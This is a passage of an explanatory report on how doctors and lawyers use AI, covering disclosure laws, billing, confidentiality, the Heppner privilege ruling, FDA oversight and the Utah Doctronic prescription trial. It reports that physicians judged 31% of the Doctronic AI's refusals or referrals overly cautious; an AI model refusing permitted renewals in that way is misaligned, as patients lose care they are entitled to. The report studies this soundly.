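The United States has no general rule requiring doctors and lawyers to disclose every use of AI, but some states and professional bodies require it for particular uses. California requires a notice on AI-written messages about a patient's health unless a licensed clinician has read them. Texas requires doctors to disclose AI they use for diagnosis, even if they check its output. Confidentiality is better protected when a contract limits what the vendor can do with the information than in a consumer chatbot account. In February 2026 a federal judge ruled that prosecutors could read documents a defendant had created with a chatbot, though other courts have protected similar material.

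### The case for telling people

Informed consent means a patient agrees to treatment after learning what matters to the decision. Patients can object to an AI tool only if they know about it. They can then ask whether the doctor agrees with the software, get a second opinion, or refuse to have the consultation recorded. They also have a reason to read the visit note closely, since AI scribes make mistakes. Most US adults say they want to be told about AI use.

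Koshmanova, Kirkove and colleagues (2026), in *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, interviewed 16 prostate cancer patients and 11 physicians in Belgium about software that would help interpret scans and avoid unnecessary biopsies. The patients disagreed about disclosure. One wanted to know when AI had influenced his doctor's opinion, and another wanted the chance to refuse an intervention if he didn't trust the AI's part in it. A third said he would not ask a plumber which tools he used: "It's his tool, he doesn't need to tell me."

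The comparison with a plumber is imperfect because a customer can usually see whether the pipe still leaks, while a patient often can't tell whether a diagnosis was right. The patient therefore has more reason to care how the doctor reached the diagnosis.

### The case against a general duty

Doctors don't list every textbook, calculator and colleague they consult. A urologist in the Belgian study said that patients usually hear the main reasoning and not all the discussions behind it. A radiologist feared that mentioning AI would make reports less clear. Other physicians considered telling patients about AI use part of respecting their autonomy, especially when AI contributes to a decision.

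Several physicians also worried about false alarms. Software designed to miss very few cancers will mark some harmless areas, and a patient who sees those marks may become anxious or want another biopsy. This is a good reason not to give patients the software's raw output, but a doctor can say that AI helped read a scan without showing every mark.

These interviews can't show how common each view is, because the patients were volunteers, mostly from a group with high trust in healthcare. Koshmanova and colleagues recruited them from a survey in which 12 of 51 patients were unsure whether AI had played a part in their diagnosis.

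Disclosure also has two practical problems. If every form carries a sentence about AI, people will stop reading it, as they have with website privacy notices. Disclosure can also put honest doctors at a disadvantage, because people rate doctors who use AI somewhat lower. Requiring everyone to disclose would remove the advantage of keeping quiet, but it would also produce the most notices, making people more likely to ignore them.

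A narrower duty, to disclose AI use only when the patient can act on the information, avoids much of this problem. A patient who knows about a recording can refuse it, and one who knows that a recommendation rests mainly on software can question it. Knowing that AI corrected the spelling in a letter gives her nothing useful to do. The hard cases are in between, such as when a doctor reaches a diagnosis alone and then checks it with AI.

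### Medicine: California, Texas and Australia

California's Assembly Bill 3030, which took effect in January 2025, applies when clinics and hospitals use generative AI to communicate with patients about their health, but not about appointments or bills. These messages must include a disclaimer and instructions for reaching a human (AGORA, *California Assembly Bill 3030*, 2024). The disclaimer must appear at the start of a letter or email, on screen throughout an online chat or video, and at both the start and end of an audio message.

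None of this applies if a licensed or certified provider has "read and reviewed" the message. The exemption covers the usual practice of having AI draft a reply and a doctor approve it. This gives clinics a good reason to have a provider check each message, but the law doesn't define how careful the review must be, so a doctor who only skims the draft can still send it without a notice. Carolyn Metnick, a health lawyer, notes concerns that the exemption could give patients a false sense of security, and advises providers not to let review become a formality.

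The California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026), prepared for an August meeting, still described the disclaimer rule as existing law. The bill it analysed, AB 1979, concerns clinicians' freedom to use their own judgement when AI informs a patient's care. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill in September, according to Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026).

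Newsom vetoed SB 903, which would have regulated AI in mental health care. According to the California Board of Behavioral Sciences, an earlier version would have allowed some uses of AI in psychotherapy with the client's consent. LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026) records final votes of 74 to 1 in the Assembly and 40 to 0 in the Senate.

Two Texas laws require disclosure of AI use in health care. Senate Bill 1188, in force since September 2025, requires practitioners who use AI for diagnosis to tell their patients and to review the records the AI creates. House Bill 149, in force since January 2026, requires providers who use AI in relation to a health service or treatment to disclose it by the day they first provide that service or treatment, or as soon as reasonably possible in an emergency. The Texas legislature could amend either law at its next regular session, in 2027.

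Human review removes the need for a notice in California, but a Texas doctor must both review AI-assisted diagnostic records and disclose the use of AI. Patients in Texas are more likely to hear about AI, but they may learn little from one general notice at the first visit about how AI affected a particular decision.

Under guidance from Ahpra, Australia's health regulator, how much a practitioner should explain about AI depends on how it is used. Ahpra expects practitioners to tell patients about their use of AI, but not to give technical details of software that helps to interpret a scan. A practitioner who uses AI to record consultations must explain more, including what happens to the patient's personal information, and should obtain informed consent. This matches disclosure to what patients can do with the information more closely than either American approach does.

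### Law: when a client must know

The American Bar Association (ABA), the largest US lawyers' organisation, set out its position in Formal Opinion 512 in July 2024. The opinion interprets the ABA's model ethics rules and is influential, but it is not binding because each state sets its own rules.

Under the opinion, lawyers don't have to disclose every use of AI. They must answer if a client asks about it, and must follow any disclosure terms in the client's contract. They must also consult the client when AI output will influence a significant decision, such as whether to settle based on a predicted verdict. If they plan to charge for the tool, they must explain the charge to the client.

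The ABA is stricter about confidential information. A "self-learning" tool adds what users type to the material it learns from, so one client's secrets might surface in an answer to somebody else. A lawyer needs the client's informed consent before entering information about a case into such a tool, and a standard sentence in the engagement letter is not enough. The lawyer must explain why she wants to use the tool, what information she would enter and how others might see or use it.

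The duties to disclose AI use and to protect confidentiality can apply separately. A lawyer who asks a public chatbot a general question about limitation periods may not need to tell the client. If she pastes in the client's witness statement to correct the grammar, she may need the client's consent, even though the AI doesn't influence her advice.

In a joint statement in December 2024, the legal regulators for the Australian states of New South Wales, Victoria and Western Australia told lawyers to record and disclose to clients when and how they had used AI in a matter, and how it affected costs. They also warned lawyers not to enter confidential or privileged information into public chatbots.

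California legislation signed in 2026 bars lawyers from handing core legal work, such as drafting briefs, to AI, according to *Newsom Signs First-in-the-Nation AI Worker and Consumer Protections* (2026), a repost of the governor's announcement. Because the restriction concerns who does the work, client consent would not lift it.

### Billing for time that AI saved

A lawyer who charges by the hour can bill only for time worked. The ABA gives the example of a lawyer who spends 15 minutes entering information into an AI tool to draft a court document. She can charge for those 15 minutes and for the time she spends checking the draft, but not for the hours she would have needed to write it herself.

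In the first trial with law students, GPT-4 cut the time needed to draft a contract by 32%. If a lawyer charging $400 an hour cut her time on a five-hour contract by the same percentage, she would work for 3.4 hours and bill $1,360 instead of $2,000. The client would save $640, and the lawyer would lose that income unless she filled the time with other paid work.

Fixed fees reverse this incentive. If the lawyer had agreed a price of $2,000, she would keep the saving and earn about $588 an hour. The ABA warns that charging the same fixed fee with AI as without it may be unreasonable. The Virginia State Bar's Legal Ethics Opinion 1901 is more permissive and doesn't require lawyers to cut a fixed fee just because AI made the work faster. Virginia's approach gives lawyers more reason to adopt useful tools. Clients can still compare prices, but they are in a poor position to bargain if they don't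 know that the work now takes an afternoon.

The ABA treats software built into a firm's ordinary systems as overhead, like its word processor. If the client agrees in advance, a firm can pass on the actual cost of a tool it pays for per use. It generally can't bill clients for the time its lawyers spend learning to use AI.

### Where confidential information goes

When a professional types a client's story into an online AI tool, the tool sends the text to computers run by the vendor or a cloud company. The vendor may store both the text and the tool's reply. How it handles them depends largely on the type of account.

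| | Typical consumer account | Typical contracted professional service |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | The vendor sets the period, and deletion may take weeks | The contract sets the period, sometimes with no storage after the reply |
| Training | Often allowed unless the user opts out | Usually forbidden by contract |
| Staff access | Reviewers may read chats, for example to investigate abuse | Limited to stated purposes such as support or security |
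| Court orders | The vendor may have to preserve or produce chats | The same, for whatever data the vendor still holds |

Readers can't tell which column applies from the brand name alone. Most Texas lawyers who use AI told their state bar that they use ChatGPT, which OpenAI sells in both consumer and business versions. A lawyer whose firm pays for a business account isn't covered by its protection when she uses her personal account at home.

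Deleting data also offers only limited protection. Baker Donelson's *Are Your AI Chats Discoverable?* reports that the court in *Jeffries v. Harcros Chemicals* barred the parties from uploading even non-confidential evidence to open AI tools, partly because nobody can practically retrieve information once a model has trained on it.

Court orders can keep chats from being deleted even when users want them gone. In May 2025 a federal court hearing copyright claims against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve chats that it would otherwise have deleted. The order, which has since ended, exempted ChatGPT Enterprise and business customers with zero-retention agreements. According to National Law Review's *Your AI Conversations Are Not Privileged* (2026), the court later ruled in the same litigation that 20 million ChatGPT logs were likely subject to compelled production. Most of the people who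 wrote those chats had no part in the dispute.

In August 2026 OpenAI asked a judge to dismiss a privacy lawsuit, arguing that the plaintiff had agreed to terms stating that the company might disclose prompts to third parties, according to MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026). This is OpenAI's argument, not a ruling, but users may be agreeing to such disclosure when they accept the terms.

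The legal protection of health information can depend on who types it into an AI tool. Under HIPAA, the main US health privacy law, a clinic needs a contract called a business associate agreement before a vendor handles identifiable patient records for it. HIPAA generally doesn't apply when a patient gives the same facts to a consumer chatbot. The July 2026 version of California's AB 1979 would place companies that offer health chatbots under the state's medical confidentiality law. The bill covers only chatbots marketed as supporting health services, so it might not protect a patient who asks a general-purpose chatbot about a lump.

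### United States v. Heppner

Legal privilege prevents an opponent from demanding certain communications between a client and a lawyer as evidence. To be privileged in the United States, a communication must be between the client and the lawyer (or their agents), stay confidential and be made to obtain or give legal advice. A separate rule, the work product doctrine, protects material prepared for a lawsuit.

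Bradley Heppner, a financial executive, learned in 2025 that he was the target of a fraud investigation. He used a consumer version of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, to prepare reports on his possible defence, though his lawyers had not asked him to. FBI agents searched his home that November and seized about 31 documents recording the exchanges. His lawyers claimed privilege because he had included information from them, had prepared the documents in order to consult them, and had later shared the contents with them.

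In *United States v. Heppner*, Rakoff (2026) rejected the claim. He held that the exchanges were not between a client and a lawyer, because Claude is not a lawyer. He also held that they were not confidential, because Anthropic's privacy policy at the time allowed it to train on users' conversations and disclose them to third parties, including government authorities. Rakoff considered the third requirement a closer question, because Heppner's lawyers said he had used Claude in order to talk to them. But they had not directed him to use it, so the test was whether he meant to get legal advice from Claude itself, and Claude disclaims giving any. Giving the documents to his lawyers afterwards could not make them privileged.

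The work product claim failed because Heppner had acted on his own and the documents did not reflect his lawyers' strategy when he created them. In Rakoff's view, the doctrine exists to protect a lawyer's thinking.

A footnote in the ruling may affect more people. Rakoff wrote that even if some of what Heppner typed had been privileged, he gave up the privilege by sharing it with Claude and Anthropic. On this reasoning, a client who pastes her lawyer's email into a consumer chatbot and asks for a simpler version could lose protection for the advice in that email.

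Rakoff suggested that Heppner's use of Claude might have been protected if his lawyers had told him to use it, because Claude might then have counted as their agent, as an accountant helping a lawyer sometimes does. A federal rule stops prosecutors from using pretrial requests to get some documents that a defendant makes for his defence, but it did not apply here because they got the documents with a search warrant.

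A jury convicted Heppner of four charges in May 2026. Kelly (2026) reports in *GWG's Heppner hires Puff Daddy's attorneys as criminal sentencing looms* that the court postponed his sentencing in October without setting a new date, and that he plans to appeal. If his new lawyers challenge the privilege ruling, an appeal could give a higher court its first chance to review it.

### Rulings that went the other way

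On 10 February 2026, the day Rakoff announced his decision in court, a Michigan judge reached the opposite conclusion about work product in the case of a woman representing herself. The table shows the main rulings described by Baker Donelson and by Gregg and Clinton (2026) in *AI Discovery After Heppner*.

| Case, 2026 | Who used AI | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *United States v. Heppner*, New York federal court, February | Defendant with lawyers, acting on his own | No protection |
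| *Warner v. Gilbarco*, Michigan federal court, February | Plaintiff without a lawyer | Protected as work product |
| *Morgan v. V2X*, Colorado federal court, March | Plaintiff without a lawyer | Protected, but he had to name the tool |
| *Tate Group v. Legacy*, Texas Business Court, June | Representative of a company with lawyers | Most chats protected |
| *Assini v. Hayward*, New York state court, June | Defendant without a lawyer | Court blocked a subpoena to OpenAI |

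The rules on sharing explain much of the difference. A client usually loses legal privilege by showing a communication to an outsider, but loses work product protection only by disclosing the material to an opponent or in a way likely to reach one. A privacy policy that lets a vendor read chats can therefore defeat privilege but leave work product protection intact. In *Warner*, Judge Anthony Patti called AI programs "tools, not persons". Paul, Weiss' *Federal Courts Reach Different Outcomes* reports his warning that if uploading information were enough to lose work product protection, almost no modern drafting software would be safe.

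Baker Donelson calls *Heppner* the outlier and distinguishes people who represent themselves from people with lawyers. A person without a lawyer is both client and advocate, so her notes reveal an advocate's thinking. But this distinction doesn't explain *Tate*, in which the company had lawyers. The wording of the rule was decisive there. Texas protects material prepared "by or for a party", according to Jones Walker, so a non-lawyer's notes can qualify for protection.

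*Heppner* is also less of an outlier on attorney-client privilege, because the other four rulings protected chats as work product and did not hold that a conversation with a chatbot counts as one with a lawyer. All five rulings come from trial-level courts and don't bind other courts.

Critics of Rakoff's ruling worry about people who need software to communicate with their lawyers. Curl and Kshirsagar (2026), in *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner*, argue that a defendant who used an AI translator could lose privilege under the ruling's reasoning. Courts have long accepted human interpreters as part of a privileged conversation, so a later court could distinguish translation from asking a chatbot for a defence strategy. In support of the ruling, the NDNY Federal Court Bar Association's *Gen AI Functions as an Interlocutor* likens a chatbot to a conversation partner. That comparison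 fits Heppner's use of Claude better than it fits a translation program.

Using a business account does not guarantee that attorney-client privilege applies. Bloomberg Government's *Heppner Shows Attorney-Client Privilege’s Fragility in AI Era* (2026) warns that the reasoning in Heppner could apply to some company chatbots that let employees ask legal questions, and recommends that lawyers oversee the use of these tools. Even with strict confidentiality terms, an employee's private exchange with a chatbot would not be a request to a lawyer.

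Courts that protect chats still let opponents learn some things about them. In *Tate*, the company had to identify every document from the other side that it had shared with ChatGPT. In another case, an expert witness had to hand over the prompts she used in her analysis, because opponents are entitled to examine an expert's methods.

The *Morgan* court allowed confidential evidence to be entered into an AI tool only if the vendor's contract barred the vendor from training on it or disclosing it, and allowed deletion on request. The judge acknowledged that this excludes most free and cheap tools, which puts people who can't afford a lawyer at a further disadvantage.

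Medical confidentiality differs from legal privilege. A doctor must keep a patient's information private, but a court can often order its release. US federal courts recognise a privilege for psychotherapy but not for medical consultations in general. A record made by an AI scribe may therefore be used in a lawsuit, even if the scribe is secure.

### Consent to recording

An ambient scribe captures the whole conversation, including remarks the doctor would never have written down. Federal wiretapping law and the laws of most states allow a recording if one participant consents, so the doctor's consent may be enough in those states. California generally requires everyone in a confidential conversation to consent.

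In November 2025 a patient, Jose Saucedo, sued Sharp HealthCare, a San Diego hospital group, in a proposed class action. He alleges that an AI scribe made by Abridge recorded his appointment without his knowledge, and that his medical record falsely stated that he had consented.

In *Ambriz v. Google*, an earlier case outside medicine, callers complained that Google's AI had listened to their calls to other companies' customer service lines. Google argued that it was only providing those companies with a tool. In February 2025 a federal judge in California allowed the case to continue because the callers had plausibly alleged that Google was capable of using the calls for its own purposes. She did not decide whether Google had broken the law. If other courts follow this reasoning, a contract that prevents a scribe vendor from using recordings for its own purposes could protect a clinic as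 well as its patients.

Lawyers face similar risks with meeting software. Ruehr, in *10 Ways To Avoid Privacy Risks Revealed In AI Notetaker Suits*, describes unproven claims that Otter.ai trained its transcription tool on users' conversations and that Granola's notetaker joined video calls without participants' knowledge. The New York City Bar Association advised in Formal Opinion 2025-6 that lawyers should get a client's consent before using AI to record a conversation, even though New York law requires only one participant's consent.

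A poster in the waiting room may not be enough where the law requires everyone's consent to being recorded. A clinician can ask aloud before starting the AI scribe, offer to take notes by hand instead, and stop the recording if the patient wants to discuss something private. The clinician should also write down the patient's answer herself, because a standard consent sentence that the software adds to every note doesn't show that anybody asked.

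## Who checks the tools and the advice they help produce?

No regulator reviews most of the AI tools that doctors and lawyers use. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that analyses scans, but much decision-support software is exempt if clinicians can review the basis for its recommendations themselves. Hospitals can test tools on their own patients, though the main national guidance on doing so is voluntary. No regulator approves legal research or drafting tools. Both professions therefore rely heavily on a doctor or lawyer checking and signing off the work, which becomes a weaker safeguard as errors become rarer.

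### From purchase to daily use

Suppose a US hospital buys two AI products. One looks for collapsed lungs on chest X-rays, so the FDA regulates it as a medical device. The other uses an LLM to summarise patients' records and probably falls outside device regulation.

| Stage | X-ray software | Record summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Before sale | The maker tests it and the FDA reviews the evidence | The vendor decides what to test |
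| Purchase | The hospital can compare its needs with the use the FDA authorised | The hospital depends on what the vendor chooses to show it |
| Before launch | The hospital may test it on its own patients | The same |
| Daily use | Doctors check the results, and the maker must report serious harm to the FDA | Doctors check the summaries, and the hospital may monitor errors |
| Updates | Major changes need FDA review or must follow a plan it has already accepted | The vendor can change the model, and the hospital has to find out and test again |

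Like the tools that summarise records, the other LLM tools that US doctors use have no FDA authorisation. The FDA has authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component but none that uses generative AI, a government spokesperson told MedTech Dive. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer who advises device companies, said that most generative AI tools on the market are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space", for example by sticking to administrative work.

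### When software escapes FDA regulation

A 2016 law, the 21st Century Cures Act, excludes some clinical decision support from the legal definition of a medical device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the law. To qualify, software must meet four conditions:

1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or patterns such as a heart tracing.
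2. It works with medical information, such as symptoms, a single blood pressure reading or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports a health professional's decision without replacing or directing the professional's judgement. Software that advises patients does not qualify.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that she does not rely primarily on the software.

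The fourth condition requires that clinicians be able to check the software's advice themselves, which is why the FDA does not check it. The agency recommends that developers meet this condition by telling users in plain language what information the software needs, how they developed it, what data they used and how well it performed in clinical studies. The software should also point out missing or unexpected patient information. Software for urgent decisions fails the condition because clinicians have no time for such a review in an emergency.

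Penda's tool, AI Consult, operates in Kenya, where the FDA has no authority, but it shows how the test could treat functions of a single product differently. The yellow alert that prompted Vyonne Njeri to examine a baby's heart included a reason she could check with a stethoscope. A red alert recommending oxygen for an infant would probably make that function a device, because it calls for immediate action. A US vendor would also have to explain the basis for GPT-4o's advice. The vendor could show the guideline behind an alert but could not describe all the data OpenAI used to train the model.

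The condition concerns what the software is designed to allow, so a tool could meet it even if doctors never open the sources it shows. In the CORA experiment, even doctors who did read the sources often gave up a right answer when a citation seemed to support a wrong one. The FDA says some developers may need to test whether users can review the recommendations, but it doesn't require evidence that users catch mistakes.

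### What the FDA changed in 2026

The FDA revised its guidance on 6 January 2026, without seeking public comment according to National Law Review, and reissued it on 29 January. The most important change concerns software that gives a single recommendation. In 2022, the FDA had expected software to give a list of options. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), an analysis by a law firm, says that software with a single recommendation can now count as a non-device. Under the FDA's own, narrower text, such software still fails the third condition for non-device status, but the agency does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The agency could therefore reverse this policy without a change in the law.

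*Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, a set of slides by two FDA officials (Faruq and Deoras, 2026), shows how small differences can bring a product back under regulation.

| The FDA does not intend to enforce device rules | The FDA still regulates |
|---|---|
| Predicts future heart problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Predicts a heart problem in the next 24 hours |
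| Turns a radiologist's written findings into a summary with a suggested diagnosis | Analyses the scan itself |
| Recommends a treatment path for chronic low back pain | Recommends one for acute back pain after an injury |

The guidance gives examples of when one answer is enough but no general rule for deciding when the alternatives are inappropriate. A developer might wrongly believe that only one diagnosis is plausible. A doctor shown a single option may simply accept it, instead of having to choose between several. The new policy could therefore increase automation bias, although the trials of AI advice did not compare single answers with lists.

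The FDA also moved its concern about urgent decisions from the third condition to the fourth, where it now discusses automation bias. Cooley objects that the agency supports this concern with only one article, from 2004. Newer evidence, including the experiments with radiologists and pathologists, largely supports the FDA.

In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI devices. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes a proposed grid that would rate risk by how independently the software acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. The FDA also asked whether it could accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. This makes sense for software that can produce too many different answers to test in advance, but only if somebody does the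 monitoring. Comments closed on 19 October, and Covington thinks formal policy could take months or years.

### Medical AI in the European Union

European device law has no close equivalent of the US exemption for recommendations that a clinician can review. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment usually needs an assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation that governments authorise to inspect devices. The EU AI Act classes AI that needs such an assessment as high-risk, and makers will also have to manage risks, control data quality, keep logs and design the product so that people can oversee it. The Act mentions automation bias as something those people should be aware of.

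These high-risk duties do not yet apply to medical devices. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation, came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. According to the European Parliament, the duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety laws. Medical devices fall under the later date, a year after the original deadline, according to HaystackID's *Council Clears the AI Act Rewrite as the Enforcement Clock Keeps Ticking*.

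The duties may also be reduced before they apply, because the European Commission can now limit them where device law already contains similar ones, according to CADE's *Council of the EU adopts AI simplification regulation under Omnibus VII*. This could spare companies from documenting the same test twice. It would affect patients only if the Commission dropped a duty that device law covers less thoroughly.

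### What hospitals check

A tool that worked well elsewhere may perform badly in a particular hospital. Suppose an alert for a dangerous infection catches 90% of patients who have it and wrongly flags 10% of those who don't. In a hospital where 10% of patients have the infection, half of the alerts are correct. Where only 2% have it, about 16% are correct, and staff may soon start to ignore them. A hospital can't learn from the vendor's test alone what share of its own alerts will be correct.

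In September 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), an industry group, published voluntary guidance for hospitals on using AI responsibly. According to Yoo, Ratican and colleagues in *Joint Commission and CHAI Release Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*, it covers governance, privacy, data security, reporting of safety events, and assessment of risk and bias. The magazine *24x7* reports that it also calls for policies on local validation and monitoring.

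The Joint Commission launched a voluntary certification for responsible AI use in June 2026, according to Digital Health Insights' *Joint Commission launches responsible AI use certification* (2026). Hooper Lundy & Bookman (2026), a law firm, notes that the programme assesses how an organisation governs AI and does not certify individual products. A certified hospital may therefore govern AI well and still use a poor tool, and patients could easily mistake the certificate for approval of the tools themselves.

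Checks on AI tools seem to be weakest after launch. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that academic medical centres examine AI tools closely, but it is often unclear who must make sure performance does not decline. She thinks vendors should do it, but said "that's not always happening". Small hospitals with no data scientists are less able to do it themselves.

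Incident reports only partly fill this gap because someone has to notice the error and connect it with the software. A nurse may report an AI note that lists the wrong drug but is much less likely to report a summary that leaves out an old allergy.

### Why nobody approves legal tools

Lawyers have no equivalent of the FDA. A company can sell a legal research or drafting tool without showing a regulator how often it is wrong, and vendors can withdraw from the public benchmarks before publication. Courts and professional bodies instead regulate lawyers, who must check what they file or send to clients.

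How much a lawyer must check depends on the tool and the task, according to the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512. In one of its examples, a lawyer who uses AI to summarise many contracts need not read them all if she has already compared the tool's summaries with a smaller set of contracts and found them accurate. This is the kind of local testing a hospital might do, but the lawyer usually has no statistician or independent set of answers. She also can't keep relying on the test once the vendor changes the model or the next client's contracts look different.

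The EU AI Act classifies AI systems as high-risk if they are intended to help judges research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to a case. It also includes similar systems for alternative dispute resolution, such as arbitration. The duties for these high-risk systems begin on 2 December 2027. The category leaves out purely administrative tools, such as software that removes names from judgments. It also leaves out the tools that lawyers use to advise clients and write briefs, so a research product sold to courts could be high-risk while a nearly identical one sold to law firms is not.

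This reflects the greater power of a judge, whose mistake can bind both sides. But most people with a legal problem never reach a judge. If an error by a lawyer's tool leads a tenant to believe wrongly that she has no claim, she may give up, and no court will review the error.

### Garfield and Utah

In England and in Utah, regulators have allowed AI to handle routine work with less human review than usual. Both kept the task narrow.

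| | Garfield | Doctronic |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Recovering unpaid debts of up to £10,000 | Renewing existing prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days |
| Main exclusions | Proposing case law | New prescriptions, changes to treatment, controlled drugs and injections |
| Who approves each step | The client | At first a physician, later nobody in most cases |
| Professional role | Named solicitors answer for the firm's work | Physicians review cases and may appear as the prescriber |

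The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) authorised Garfield.Law in May 2025 as the first purely AI-based law firm in England and Wales. Its software drafts payment reminders, formal demands and claim forms, and checks facts such as time limits and company records, according to Deneys' *UK's Solicitors Regulatory Authority authorises first purely AI-based firm*. Law Gazette reports that approval took eight months.

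The SRA required Garfield to have processes for checking the quality of work, protecting confidential information and avoiding conflicts of interest. Garfield must have insurance, and its solicitors are responsible for everything the system produces. The firm also had to supervise claims more closely during the launch. The system is banned from proposing case law, the task in which LLMs have most often embarrassed lawyers, but debt claims seldom need case law.

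Client approval is a good check on only some errors. A plumber chasing an unpaid invoice knows the amount and the date, but probably not whether the claim form includes the right kind of interest. The debtor might not catch the mistake either, since most defendants in the Los Angeles debt cases never responded.

Utah's trial goes further because the AI makes a medical decision. In January 2026 the state waived some licensing rules for a year so that Doctronic, a health technology company, could use software to renew prescriptions. Federal law does not technically allow this either, but the FDA has signalled that it will not intervene, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

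Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) describes how Doctronic's software handles prescription renewals. A patient proves her identity and photographs the label on her medicine. The software compares the label with a national prescription database and asks about side effects, other drugs, allergies, recent illnesses and laboratory tests. It then sends the renewal to a pharmacy or refers the patient to a physician. In the first phase, a physician must authorise every renewal. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will then check 10% of cases and finally a random sample.

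Over the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases. Doctronic's physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations and asked for more information about the rest, which a second physician then reviewed. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two considered the renewal appropriate. The second physician apparently saw only the cases that the first had questioned, so the second review could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. If second physicians had also reviewed the approvals, they would probably have questioned some of them.

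A similar Utah trial run by the company Legion requires agreement above 98% on the first 250 requests and above 99% on the next 1,000, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. Doctronic's figures would miss both targets, though the two companies may count agreement differently.

Most disagreements seem to have been minor. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's early status report, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, lists none above "minor-to-moderate" risk and no serious safety incidents. It also reports no robust evidence of benefit yet. The AI refused or referred the other 28% of requests, and physicians called 31% of those decisions overly cautious. Doctronic says it can adjust the system to approve more. That would save physicians time, but the AI might then approve requests from a few patients it now refers for good reason.

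The physicians reviewing the AI's work judged each case on information the AI had collected, so a physician who agrees with the AI may have missed the same things. If a patient forgets to mention a new kidney problem, neither the AI nor the physician will know about it. Her health record could reveal it, and the State of Utah later listed better use of such records among its changes to the trial.

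In April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the programme immediately. The board had learned of the trial only after its launch, and warned that patients who renew without an assessment could stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) answered that a physician was still reviewing every renewal. The department was right, but it did not address the later phases, when most renewals will get no such review.

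Doctronic's best argument is that ordinary prescription renewals are often no more careful than those handled by its AI. Clinicians frequently renew a prescription without speaking to the patient, whereas the software asks about side effects every time. A fair trial would compare the AI with that routine practice, not with a thorough appointment. It would also count the patients who ran out of medicine because they could not reach a doctor.

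After seven months, Doctronic was still in its first phase. Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* that by October Utah had four such trials and two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, had joined.

### What a reviewer needs

A professional's approval of AI-assisted advice protects a patient or client only if the professional could have found a mistake in it. To do that, the professional needs time, knowledge that did not come from the AI, access to the sources and freedom to disagree.

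Time to check is often the first thing missing. Njeri's colleagues in Nairobi may have only ten minutes per patient for the examination, the record and any alerts. AI can also cause a shortage of time. If a manager expects a doctor to see more patients because software writes her notes, she loses the time she needed to check them.

How much a reviewer knows independently of the tool varies with the task. A doctor can check an AI scribe's note against her own memory of the visit, though less well at the end of the day than straight afterwards. A partner who has argued employment cases for 20 years may notice that a brief applies the wrong test. A new associate who has always researched with AI may miss the error, and in ten years she may be the partner who reviews the briefs.

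Without the sources, a reviewer can judge only whether the text sounds right. She needs the original recording, scan or full judgment, because an AI summary of it may contain the same error as the text.

A professional's freedom to disagree depends on the employer as well as the software. Penda improved its results by ranking officers on how they handled red alerts, but ranking could also discourage an officer from rejecting an alert she rightly believes is wrong. In the Delaware case, the local lawyer who received a brief at the last minute could in theory have refused to sign it, but his client might then have missed the deadline.

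A professional's name can remain on work that the professional no longer reviews. Utah's agreement with Doctronic protects physicians from some licensing penalties if their only reliance on the AI is as the "named prescriber" and they have no direct contact with the patient. In the later phases, a pharmacist could receive a prescription renewal under the name of a physician who never looked at it.

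### When errors become rare

A reviewer can correct the AI's errors but can also replace right answers with wrong ones. Let *e* be the AI's error rate, *c* the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and *w* the share of its right answers that she wrongly changes. The error rate after review is:

e × (1 − c) + (1 − e) × w

Suppose, as an invented example, that a reviewer corrects 60% of errors and wrongly changes 2% of right answers. For every 1,000 answers:

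| Errors before review | Errors she misses | Errors she adds | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40 | 18 | 58 |
| 30 | 12 | 19 | 31 |
| 10 | 4 | 20 | 24 |

The same reviewer nearly halves the errors of a poor tool but more than doubles those of a very good one. Her review leaves the error rate unchanged when the AI is wrong about 3.2% of the time. This rate is w / (c + w), where c is the share of the AI's errors she corrects and w is the share of its correct answers she makes wrong.

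The lung pathology study shows that this can happen with real experts. The pathologists avoided 27 of the software's mistakes but were wrong in about 340 cases where it was right.

Reviewers may also get worse at finding errors as errors become rarer. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people looked for a target in images resembling airport baggage scans. They missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Reading a clinical note is a different task, but a doctor who has approved 200 accurate notes in a row may well read the next one less carefully.

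These results do not justify removing the professional everywhere. The formula gives all errors equal weight, but a reviewer who adds several trivial mistakes and prevents one fatal overdose has done more good than harm. A hospital could also tell reviewers to overrule the AI only for a stated reason, which should reduce *w*. An AI's error rate can also change suddenly. If an update causes a tool to mix up two patients' records, a doctor who knows her patients may notice long before the vendor does.

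### Other ways to check

The alternatives to reviewing every case miss different errors.

| Method | Best at finding | Likely to miss |
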